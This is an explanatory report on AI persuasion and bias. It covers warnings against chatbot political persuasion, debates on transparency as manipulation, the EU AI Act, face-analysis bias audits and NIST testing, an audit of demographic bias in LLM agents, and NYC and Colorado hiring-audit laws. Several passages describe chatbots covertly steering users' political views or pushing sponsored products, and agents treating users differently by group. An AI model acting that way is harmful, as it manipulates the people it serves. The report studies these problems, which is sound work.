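In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) isolated the effect of a warning by giving it to a random half of the people facing the same chatbot. They ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. In the first, people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and in the second they discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The chatbot argued against their view unless they had started near the middle. Before the conversation, the warned half read that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively.

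The warning cut the change in people's views by about 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). It removed about 2 points on a 100-point scale, while unwarned people moved about 8 points on average. These two averages weight the topics differently, so dividing one by the other would be wrong, but they suggest that the 48% figure depends partly on how one combines the results. Telling people which side the chatbot would take added no detectable protection.

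This warning may have worked where the one about autocomplete failed because a person debating a chatbot can treat it as an opponent and look for flaws in its argument. A person using autocomplete is writing their own essay and has no opponent to argue with. Shoppers had asked the chatbot for help and may have wanted to be convinced. This explanation is a guess, because none of the experiments tested the same warning in different settings.

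A warning about bias can also make people less open to accurate arguments. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about a belief that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers instructed the model to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Before the conversation, some people read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman with one of that party's politicians.

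This message reduced persuasion by 28%, and the share of people who fully abandoned the mistaken belief fell from 34% to 22%. In the transcripts, people who had read it wrote more and argued back more, so they were not just ignoring the chatbot. They resisted a truthful chatbot much as others had resisted a one-sided one. Trust in AI did not fall noticeably in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, but the experiments did not test whether people who read the warning became better at telling sound arguments from poor ones.

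### Can transparency itself manipulate?

Philosophers disagree about whether a disclosure can be a form of manipulation. Hao Wang argues in *Transparency as Manipulation?* (2022) that it can. Drawing on Michel Foucault's account of disciplinary power, he says that publishing how an algorithm judges people also tells them how to behave, and makes those standards seem scientific. For example, once borrowers learn which habits raise their credit score, they may reorganise their finances around it and stop asking whether the lender's idea of a good borrower is fair. The disclosure is accurate, but it also serves the lender by making borrowers easier to manage.

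In *Algorithmic Transparency and Manipulation* (2023), Michael Klenk agrees that openness can be used to manipulate people, but he rejects the idea that manipulation works by exploiting their vulnerabilities. On his "indifference view", people manipulate when they try to influence someone and choose their method because it works, without caring whether it reveals good reasons to that person. A lender that published whichever facts produced the most loan applications, without caring whether they helped borrowers decide well, would be manipulating them even if every fact were true. It would not be manipulating them if it published its criteria to help them make sound decisions, even if they were desperate for credit.

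Their dispute affects what the remedy should be. If Wang is right, better-written notices won't help while the organisation that issues them keeps its power to set the standards, so the people it judges need some say over those standards. On Klenk's view, it matters how a vendor chose its disclosures. Outsiders can rarely observe that, although internal tests that compared notices only by their effect on sales would be good evidence of indifference.

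Whether manipulation has to be hidden also matters for the experiment on basic income. If it does, the open chatbot did not manipulate anyone. On Klenk's view it may have, because the researchers set it to argue against whatever opinion a person already held, regardless of which side had the better case. A defender could reply that the chatbot still gave people genuine arguments to consider.

### The EU's ban and its disclosure duty

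The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems as well as requiring disclosure. Article 5, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour, or aims to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The article separately bans systems that harmfully distort people's behaviour by exploiting their age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

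The harm requirement leaves much steering outside the ban. A chatbot that talks someone into a sponsored e-book is unlikely to cause significant harm, and according to the Act's preamble, common and lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation. A small political shift across millions of users is harder to classify. Article 5 makes no exception for manipulation that a vendor has disclosed, which is sensible because warnings often failed in these experiments.

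Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Vendors must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is already obvious. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Neither duty requires anyone to disclose an AI system's slant, so a chatbot could announce that it was an AI and then recommend whatever its owner preferred. EU consumer law separately requires companies to disclose paid placement in search results.

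### What notices do achieve

A notice is most useful when people can act on it. ChatGPT users who dislike ads can hide them, pay for a plan without them, or accept fewer messages on the free plan. People can also change how they question a chatbot. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a user prompt of about thirty tokens defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. A table probably helps because the model has to describe rival products under the same headings, which makes it harder to favor one of them. But a shopper won't think to ask for a table without some reason to suspect the chatbot.

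Notices can also make a vendor lose customers. In the experiment on basic income, users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely than others to think it biased, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, but the researchers had not disclosed the chatbot's instructions. A clear notice would let people decide whether to use the chatbot before they had used it for eight weeks, and would give journalists and rival companies something definite to check.

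For systems that judge people, the main benefit of a notice is the chance to object. EU data protection law gives people the right to contest certain important decisions made without human involvement, and to have a person reconsider them. Someone who loses a benefit or is refused a loan can use that right only if they know that a computer made the decision. Some hiring laws require notices to job applicants for similar reasons. Such a notice has to arrive in time for the applicant to object, and include the decision and the name of someone with the authority to change it. It doesn't have to make the applicant better at resisting influence, because no one is trying to persuade them.

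## Do vendors correct bias after outsiders publish test results?

Outsiders can put pressure on a vendor directly by testing its product and publishing results that name the vendor, whereas a notice leaves it to the affected person to object or go elsewhere. In the best-documented attempt, outsiders tested software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, and large improvements followed within months.

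### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++. All three companies sold these products to software developers through an API, so the researchers had black-box access without the vendors' help.

Tests on the usual photo collections could easily have missed a problem with dark skin, because light-skinned people made up 79.6% of one collection and 86.2% of another. The researchers therefore built their own set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries partly because women held a high share of the seats. A dermatologist placed each person on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale of skin types, and the researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They recorded gender as male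 or female because the products used only those two labels.

This table gives the share of each group that the products misclassified in spring 2017.

| Group | Share of the test set | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
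| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

A buyer who saw only the bottom row might have thought that Microsoft's product was about 94% accurate for everybody. Even separate figures for women and for darker-skinned people would have understated the problem, which was worst for darker-skinned women.

Some of the African portraits were of lower quality than the European ones, which could have explained the gap. The researchers checked this with the South African portraits, which were consistently good and included many people of each skin type. On those, Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women but no men or lighter-skinned women. Skin colour itself may not have been the whole cause, as Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that the training data may also have lacked certain face shapes and ways of presenting gender.

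### The vendors' new versions

On 19 December 2017, the researchers sent the three companies the paper with the vendors' names removed. The named results became public in February 2018. Computer security researchers follow a similar procedure, which gives a company time to fix a flaw before the public learns of it.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about 190. The researchers also tested two companies that the first study had not named: Amazon, which was promoting its Rekognition software to police forces, and Kairos, a small face recognition company.

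| Vendor | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, 2018 | Gap between best and worst group, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named) | 20.8% | 1.5% | 1.5 points |
| Face++ (named) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 3.6 points |
| IBM (named) | 34.7% | 17.0% | 16.7 points |
| Kairos (not named) | Not measured | 22.5% | 22.5 points |
| Amazon (not named) | Not measured | 31.4% | 31.4 points |

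The named companies had cut their error rates on darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Their overall error rates also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 points, so they did not have to make the software worse for anyone else.

### Did the publicity cause the repairs?

The main reason to think so is the comparison with Amazon and Kairos. In August 2018 their results looked much like those of the named companies before the audit, which suggests that the whole industry had not been improving at the same rate. But nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved from a worse starting point.

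The companies also differed in other ways. Buolamwini and Gebru had picked vendors with large market shares and public demonstrations of their products, and Amazon entered the follow-up because of its police business. The companies named were not chosen at random, and the comparison covers only five companies. Kairos is also a poor comparison because it knew about the problem, and its chief executive had publicly discussed Gender Shades.

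The companies' announcements are more direct evidence. Microsoft and IBM both mentioned the audit when they released their new versions. Megvii's product improved the most, but the company said little in English, so its reasons are unclear.

A vendor could also have tuned its software to this test. The researchers had not shared the photographs, but their paper named the six parliaments, and anyone could have collected similar portraits from the parliaments' websites. IBM did build its own version of the test. Testing on different faces would help show whether the improvement was real. By the time researchers ran such a test, Amazon was also among the named vendors.

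### Amazon's objections

After Raji and Buolamwini's results came out in January 2019, Amazon's cloud computing division, AWS, disputed them in a post titled *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, which called the paper "misleading". In the extracts reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Amazon objected that the researchers had tested facial analysis, which guesses traits such as gender, rather than facial recognition, which matches a face to a particular person. It also said its own extensive tests gave better results. VentureBeat reported that Amazon had found "no difference" in accuracy between ethnic groups with an updated version of Rekognition, and had criticised the paper for not stating a confidence threshold.

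Amazon was right that classifying gender and matching faces are different tasks. A product that mistakes a woman for a man will not necessarily mistake her for a wanted criminal. A police force therefore could not use the audit to estimate how many false matches to expect, but the audit did give buyers a reason to ask about them.

The threshold matters because some products attach a confidence score to each answer, and a customer can ignore the answers with low scores. Ignoring them can change the measured error rate a lot. On its own version of the test, IBM counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident, and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. Both figures may be correct, but Buolamwini and Gebru had found that IBM's software was least confident about darker-skinned women. A strict threshold would therefore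 probably discard more of their photographs than of any other group's, and a product that often declines to answer for one group is still biased against it.

### Did the improvement spread?

*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai in October 2019 with 1,600 photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four groups. No earlier public audit had covered Clarifai. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy.

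| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing gender | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Estimating age | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Naming the celebrity | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
| Detecting a smile | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |

Microsoft's improvement in gender classification carried over to new faces, which makes it less likely that the company had tuned its software only to the parliamentary portraits. Amazon's gap had almost disappeared nine months after the follow-up named the company. This looks like a second case of a vendor correcting bias after being named, but the results are only loosely comparable. Celebrity photographs are common online and may have been in the vendors' training data, and Amazon said it had already updated its software when the 2018 results appeared.

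Microsoft and Amazon both had gaps of about 29 points in the accuracy of their age estimates, and both did worst on darker-skinned women. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may lead companies to fix only the tasks that outsiders have tested. The age figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because nobody had measured those gaps before and they may have been shrinking too. Clarifai, which had faced no such pressure, had a smaller age gap than either company, partly because it did badly for everyone. About 55% of its estimates were close enough to count as correct, compared with 74% of Microsoft's.

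Raji and colleagues also doubt that guessing gender was the best feature to repair, since it leaves out non-binary people and can harm transgender people even when its errors are evenly spread. As part of its repairs, IBM tried to make its data more diverse by collecting Flickr photographs of people who had never agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset.

In June 2020, during mass protests over racism and policing in the United States, all three big American vendors limited their sales of face recognition. IBM left the market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until a federal law regulated the technology. Campaigners had cited the Gender Shades audit for two years, including in a letter asking Amazon to stop selling to police. The timing suggests the protests finally prompted the companies to act, but the audit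 had given their critics figures to use.

### Repeated testing by NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests algorithms on the task that Amazon said the audit had missed. Vendors from any country can submit face recognition algorithms for free, and NIST publishes the results by name. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk by a NIST scientist who works on the tests, notes that NIST does not share its test photographs. This makes it much harder for vendors to tune their products to the test than it was with the parliamentary portraits.

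NIST measures two kinds of error. A false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person, and a false positive is a match between two different people. For someone unlocking a phone, a false negative usually means trying again. When NIST published its first large study of demographic differences in 2019, it explained that a false positive in a police search puts the wrong person on a list for further scrutiny.

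The 2019 study tested 189 algorithms on 18.27 million images. When comparing two photographs, many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false positives for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. But a few highly accurate algorithms for searching databases had no detectable gap in false positives, according to an extract from the report published by Explore AI Ethics (2019).

Even tiny error rates matter when a system searches a large database. If the software compares a photograph with n others and wrongly matches each with probability f, the chance of at least one false match is

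1 − (1 − f)ⁿ ≈ n × f, as long as n × f is small

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, gives an example of a database with 20,000 women and 80,000 men, searched by software that confuses only people of the same sex. If the false match rate per comparison, f, is 1 in 100,000 for women and 1 in 10 million for men, a search for a woman who isn't in the database returns a false match about 20% of the time, compared with 0.8% for a man who isn't in it. The rate is about 25 times as high for women, even though they make up only a fifth of the database.

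NIST's test groups people by sex and four regions of birth, which stand in for ethnicity. One algorithm falsely matched East Asian women about 200 times as often as Eastern European women. The database contained 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, and after adjusting for that, the false match rate per comparison was still about 60 times as high. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. A buyer who reads the tables can therefore avoid most of the disparity by choosing a different product.

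It is harder to say how far the gaps have narrowed since 2019, because NIST does not publish yearly averages. NIST says that leading algorithms are very accurate but still "generally distribute errors unevenly", and that "some developers" have dealt with the differences. In a June 2026 talk, Grother described broad gains in accuracy since 2017 but still listed demographics among the caveats. Overall error has fallen more consistently than the gaps have.

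The way companies set up these systems helps explain why. Software declares a match when two faces score above a chosen threshold of similarity. For the false-positive tables in *FRTE Demographics*, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that it makes about three false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall. If a vendor's algorithm gets better at telling faces apart, it then misses fewer matches but makes the same total number of false ones, which can remain just as unevenly distributed among groups. To narrow that gap, a developer usually has to target it directly, for instance by training on more faces from the groups whose members the software confuses.

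Accuracy and fairness can still improve together. In May 2026, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that average error and demographic gaps were both falling among the newest age-estimation algorithms. Public rankings also give vendors a commercial reason to compete on fairness. In 2022, for example, the French company Idemia announced that, based on NIST's results, its algorithm was more than twice as fair as its most accurate rivals, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*.

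But a corrected algorithm helps only after a deployer installs it, and Grother warns against continuing to use old ones. It also can't correct what officers do with a match. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to false matches by March 2026. In one case, police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect in the surveillance footage was not pregnant.

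### Audits of language models

Many of the decisions people now hand to AI agents have no right answer, so auditors of language models look for choices that change with a person's group instead of counting wrong answers. Many earlier audits did this for hiring or criminal justice. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, November 2026) extended the search to everyday life.

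The researchers took activities from a US government survey of how people spend their time, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 write a scenario for each activity with two reasonable options. A language model invented 20 characters for each race, gender identity or political ideology, with names, backgrounds and preferences. GPT-5.4 then played each character and chose an option. The researchers measured bias by the demographic parity difference, which is the gap between the groups that chose an option at the highest and lowest rates. In one scenario, every character from four of the ideological groups filled in the census online, but only 25% of the "very conservative" ones did, a difference of 0.75.

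The audit found statistically significant differences in 506 of 804 combinations of an activity with race, gender or ideology. Non-binary characters tended to choose privacy, for example by walking to a quieter toilet farther away. Native American and Pacific Islander characters more often avoided apps and forms. An agent that assumed a real user would avoid them too might phone a clinic instead of booking online, or text a plumber instead of asking for a written estimate, leaving the user with fewer records if something went wrong.

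These numbers do not measure how common such bias is, because the researchers were looking for it. When a scenario showed no significant difference, the model could write up to three replacements. With four attempts at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce a "significant" result about 19% of the time, or in up to roughly 150 of the 804 combinations. The audit found far more than that, so most of the cases are probably not due to chance.

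Alexander and colleagues reran 306 cases on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, and the differences ran in the same direction in 92.8% of cases for Gemini and 94.1% for Qwen. However, all three models played the same model-generated characters. If the conservative characters were described as preferring paper, any model that followed the description would choose the paper form. The bias would then lie partly in how a model describes people and partly in how it acts for them. Commercial agents usually have to infer a user's group from other information, which this experiment did not test.

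The researchers then showed pairs of cases to 500 Americans and asked which case more urgently needed a review for bias. People who saw the same pair agreed 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance. Some objected to a stereotype that others thought realistic. One participant doubted a result in which male characters called caregivers more often than female ones, arguing that women pay more attention to children's needs.

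It is too early to tell whether OpenAI, Google or Alibaba will change anything because of the atlas. OpenAI responded to Convovo's election test a month earlier by objecting to the method, much as Amazon had in 2019. Amazon's product still improved, so a public denial is not good evidence that a company will leave a problem alone.

### Why naming worked for face analysis

Gender Shades reported results that anyone could understand. IBM's software was wrong about 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men, and the company could check the answer for each photograph. A journalist cannot sum up 506 small decisions as simply, and a vendor can dispute many of them individually.

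Naming several competitors at once probably helped too. Raji and Buolamwini argue that once one company reacts, the others have to follow or look worse. The atlas puts less of this pressure on companies because three rival models behaved alike, so a customer offended by one has no obviously better choice among them.

The repair was also fairly easy. The companies attributed their progress largely to more varied training data, and they made the changes in about six months at most. The changes also made their products more accurate overall, which the companies would have wanted anyway. Vendors have less reason to make a repair that lowers revenue or accuracy, and Gender Shades does not show how they would respond to an audit that called for one.

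Buyers mattered as well, though the evidence about them is thinner. Software developers could compare products and switch between them, and large companies and public bodies had reputations to protect, but nobody measured how many customers left or threatened to. Buyers who compared products needed the second test as much as the first. IBM was the first to release a new version and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, but only the retest showed that the error rate for this group was still about 17% without a confidence threshold.

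## Do laws requiring published bias audits work?

Gender Shades tested only selected companies, and a vendor it left out faced less pressure to change. A law can reach further by requiring every organisation that uses a certain kind of system to pay for an audit and publish the results. New York City passed the first such law for commercial systems, Local Law 144, in late 2021. It took effect in July 2023, after two delays.

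### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants for jobs in the city or to choose employees for promotion. The duties fall on the employer, although most employers lease their tools from vendors.

Many hiring programs fall outside the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool counts only if the employer does one of three things with its output:

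- relies on it alone
- gives it more weight than any other criterion
- uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, such as a recruiter's judgement

An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year. If the tool accepts or rejects applicants, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. If it scores them, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scored above the median of the whole sample. The auditor uses these rates to calculate impact ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. The law doesn't require figures on age or disability.

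The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates at least ten business days in advance that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer has to provide one only if another law requires it, for instance because of a disability.

Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. A single violation that lasted all year would cost at most $547,500, but the text doesn't specify whether violations are counted per tool, per job advertisement or per applicant. The law gives applicants no new right to sue.

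The law also sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer could post a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other laws against discrimination would still apply. The city was relying on publication to give employers a reason to choose fairer tools, because applicants could avoid employers with bad figures and regulators or lawyers could investigate them.

### Looking for the audits

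*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether a job seeker could find the required documents. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students and researchers found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). The shares were about the same among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time.

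The students found no posted audit for 373 employers, about 95% of those they checked, but the study could not show how many of these were breaking the law. The number could be anywhere from none to all of them. Some may not use an automated tool at all. Others may use one but give the score no more weight than work experience, which makes them exempt. Some may have posted the audit somewhere the students didn't look, or sent their notices by email, which the students couldn't see because they didn't apply for any jobs. And some may be ignoring the law. Employers with identical software can have different duties, depending on how much weight their managers give the score, and outsiders can't observe that.

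Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". They also asked the employers directly. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used automated tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for jobs in New York. That may count as a success for the law, but applicants for those jobs then depend on human reviewers, whose bias no one has to measure.

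The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouse or restaurant jobs. Ordinary applicants would probably find it harder to locate an audit than the students did, because the students had training and knew what to look for. Even so, the students clicked through an average of 19 pages when searching for an audit report. None of the reports they found explained the results well enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

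### What the posted audits leave out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool used for one type of position. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted an audit.

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. The law lets auditors leave these people out of the calculation as long as they report how many there were, and in several audits they outnumbered the applicants whose details were known. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues worked out the highest and lowest selection rates that each group could really have had. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x further applicants have no recorded group, then

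s/(n + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

Suppose a tool selects 50% of white applicants and 45 of the 100 applicants known to be Black, which gives an impact ratio of 0.90. Another 50 applicants did not state their race. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them, the true selection rate for Black applicants would be 45/150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.60. If the tool selected them instead, the ratio would be 1.27.

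This calculation showed that 70% of the impact ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. That is a worst case, since the missing applicants cannot all belong to every group at once. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the share fell to 28%. A regulator could not see this uncertainty from the published ratios alone.

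The law also lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide a problem at one of them. For example, a large employer might use a tool on 9,000 men and 9,000 women and select 30% of each. A small employer might use it on 1,000 men and 1,000 women, with a stricter cut-off for some jobs, and select 30% of the men but only 15% of the women. The small employer's impact ratio would be 0.50. In the pooled data, the selection rates would be 30% for men and 28.5% for women, so both employers could post a ratio of 0.95.

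Readers usually couldn't tell how much of a report's data came from the employer that posted it. Reports about tools from the vendor HireVue, posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, appeared to include results from the same analysis. That analysis may have pooled data from several employers, which would be lawful, but an applicant to JetBlue still wouldn't know whether the figures described JetBlue's hiring.

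An auditor can use test data when there are too few real records, as 16% of the reports did. In one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random. Random scores come out roughly equal for every group whatever the tool does, so they can't show whether it is biased.

Even complete data can mislead, because the scoring rate counts everyone above the median, while an employer may interview only the top scorers. Suppose 55 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women score above the median. The impact ratio is 45/55, or 0.82. If the employer interviews the 20 highest scorers and 15 of them are men, women get interviews at a third of the men's rate, but the audit doesn't have to report this.

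Despite these omissions, 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of the low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex. In Wright and colleagues' earlier sample, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. The two findings are compatible because a full audit contains about 20 ratios, so an audit is much more likely to have at least one low ratio than any single ratio is to be low. Some low ratios may reflect chance in small groups. The smallest groups often don't appear, because auditors may leave out any that make up less than 2% of the data. In Wright and colleagues' sample, auditors left out a fifth of the ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

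It is difficult to say whether the tools have improved. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year. Some of the later reports seemed to use data from the same period as the earlier ones. Employers and auditors sometimes replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address, erasing the earlier figures unless someone had saved a copy.

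### Why an employer may prefer not to post

An employer that posts a low impact ratio gives potential opponents evidence to use in a discrimination lawsuit. If it doesn't post the audit, it risks only a fine from the city. Suppose an employer's audit finds a ratio of 0.6, and the employer thinks that not posting it carries a 2% risk of the maximum yearly fine, an expected cost of about $11,000. If posting the audit made the employer 5 percentage points more likely to lose a $1 million lawsuit, the expected cost would be $50,000, so a lawyer could reasonably advise against posting.

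The chance of a fine probably matters more than its size. New York's theoretical maximum fine for a year is more than the $365,000 that the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid in 2023 to settle the first federal case about bias in automated hiring, but the city almost never imposes such large fines, so employers have little reason to fear them.

If employers with bad results are less likely to post their audits, the posted audits will look fairer than the tools in use. Suppose 100 employers have their tools audited, and the impact ratio for women is 0.9 for 60 of the tools and 0.7 for the other 40. If half of the employers with the higher ratio post their audits, but only one in ten of those with the lower ratio do, the public will see 30 audits with a ratio of 0.9 and 4 with a ratio of 0.7.

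| | All 100 tools | The 34 posted audits |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a ratio below 0.8 | 40% | 12% |
| Average impact ratio | 0.82 | 0.88 |

If the four employers with bad results took down their audits the next year, every posted ratio would be 0.9. The published figures would improve even though no employer had changed its tool.

There is some direct evidence that employers withhold audits. Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed auditors for a companion study to Null Compliance. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post it. Some also believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the four-fifths threshold. Auditors may have a commercial interest in describing the market that way, but they also see results that the public doesn't. Wright and colleagues found one employer that had removed a report showing ratios below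 0.8 for two groups. The employer didn't reply when they asked why, and it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

Selective publication can't fully explain the published results, because more than half of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected included a low ratio. Some employers evidently post unfavourable results, perhaps because they take the law seriously or think one low figure among 20 is easy to defend. Without knowing how many audits employers have withheld, nobody can calculate how misleading the posted ones are.

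The risks of publishing an audit may have changed in 2026, when the Justice Department issued an opinion against the four-fifths guideline and the EEOC moved to rescind it. Both actions make a federal case over a low ratio less likely, which removes one reason for not publishing an audit but also one reason to correct the tool. Applicants can still bring private claims.

### How the city enforced the law

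New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective".

The department examined the posted audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff later examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. The Comptroller did not rule on whether these were actual violations, and some companies may have had more than one.

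Timko and Schmidt note in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the companies the department checked came from lists, compiled at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had published audits. An employer that had posted nothing wouldn't have been on those lists, which made it even safer not to post an audit.

Complaints were unlikely to fill this gap. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's complaint line, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer. Rejected applicants also can't easily tell whether an employer used a tool without announcing it, so few people would have known to complain.

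In its reply, the department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first claim is weak because the department had done little to look for non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training, checks on whether employers renew their audits each year, and more technical help from the city's technology office. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, to study why complaints were so rare, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

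Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which produced about a fifth of the audit reports in Gerchick and colleagues' sample and would gain business from stricter enforcement. DLA Piper, which advises employers, gives the same main figures as Timko and Schmidt.

Soon after the review, in early 2026, Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has also given the department more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities, along with pricing, subscriptions and workers' rights, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. A new research and analytics division could help the department assess audits that its staff had previously accepted. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers,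 NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. The City Council also passed *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

More enforcement would make it riskier for employers not to publish an audit, but it wouldn't settle which employers the law covers. The department would still have to find out how much weight each employer gives to a tool's score. It can issue subpoenas, so it could demand information that the Cornell students couldn't.

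### Colorado

In 2024 Colorado passed a more ambitious law that would have required vendors and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including impact assessments. Businesses objected, the state postponed the start from February to June 2026, and xAI challenged the law in court. On 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, so the original law never took effect.

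The new law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). Its remaining requirements are mostly disclosures to the people and organisations involved in a decision (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Vendors must give deployers documentation on a system's intended uses, types of training data and known limitations. Deployers must tell people that they use the system. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the system played, and the person can correct false data and ask for a human to reconsider. The law covers decisions about jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance, health care and public benefits.

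Colorado's law avoids two of the faults in New York's. It applies to vendors as well as deployers, and employers can't escape it just by giving the score slightly less weight. It covers any system whose output affects a decision and is more than a trivial factor in it. But it doesn't require anyone to measure bias or publish an impact ratio, so it won't produce a public collection of audits, even a misleadingly favourable one like New York's.

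Enforcement will also be lenient at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing. His department published draft rules in October 2026 and said it would initially concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked instead for a binding delay of at least 12 months. The privacy organisation EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules.

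### California and Illinois

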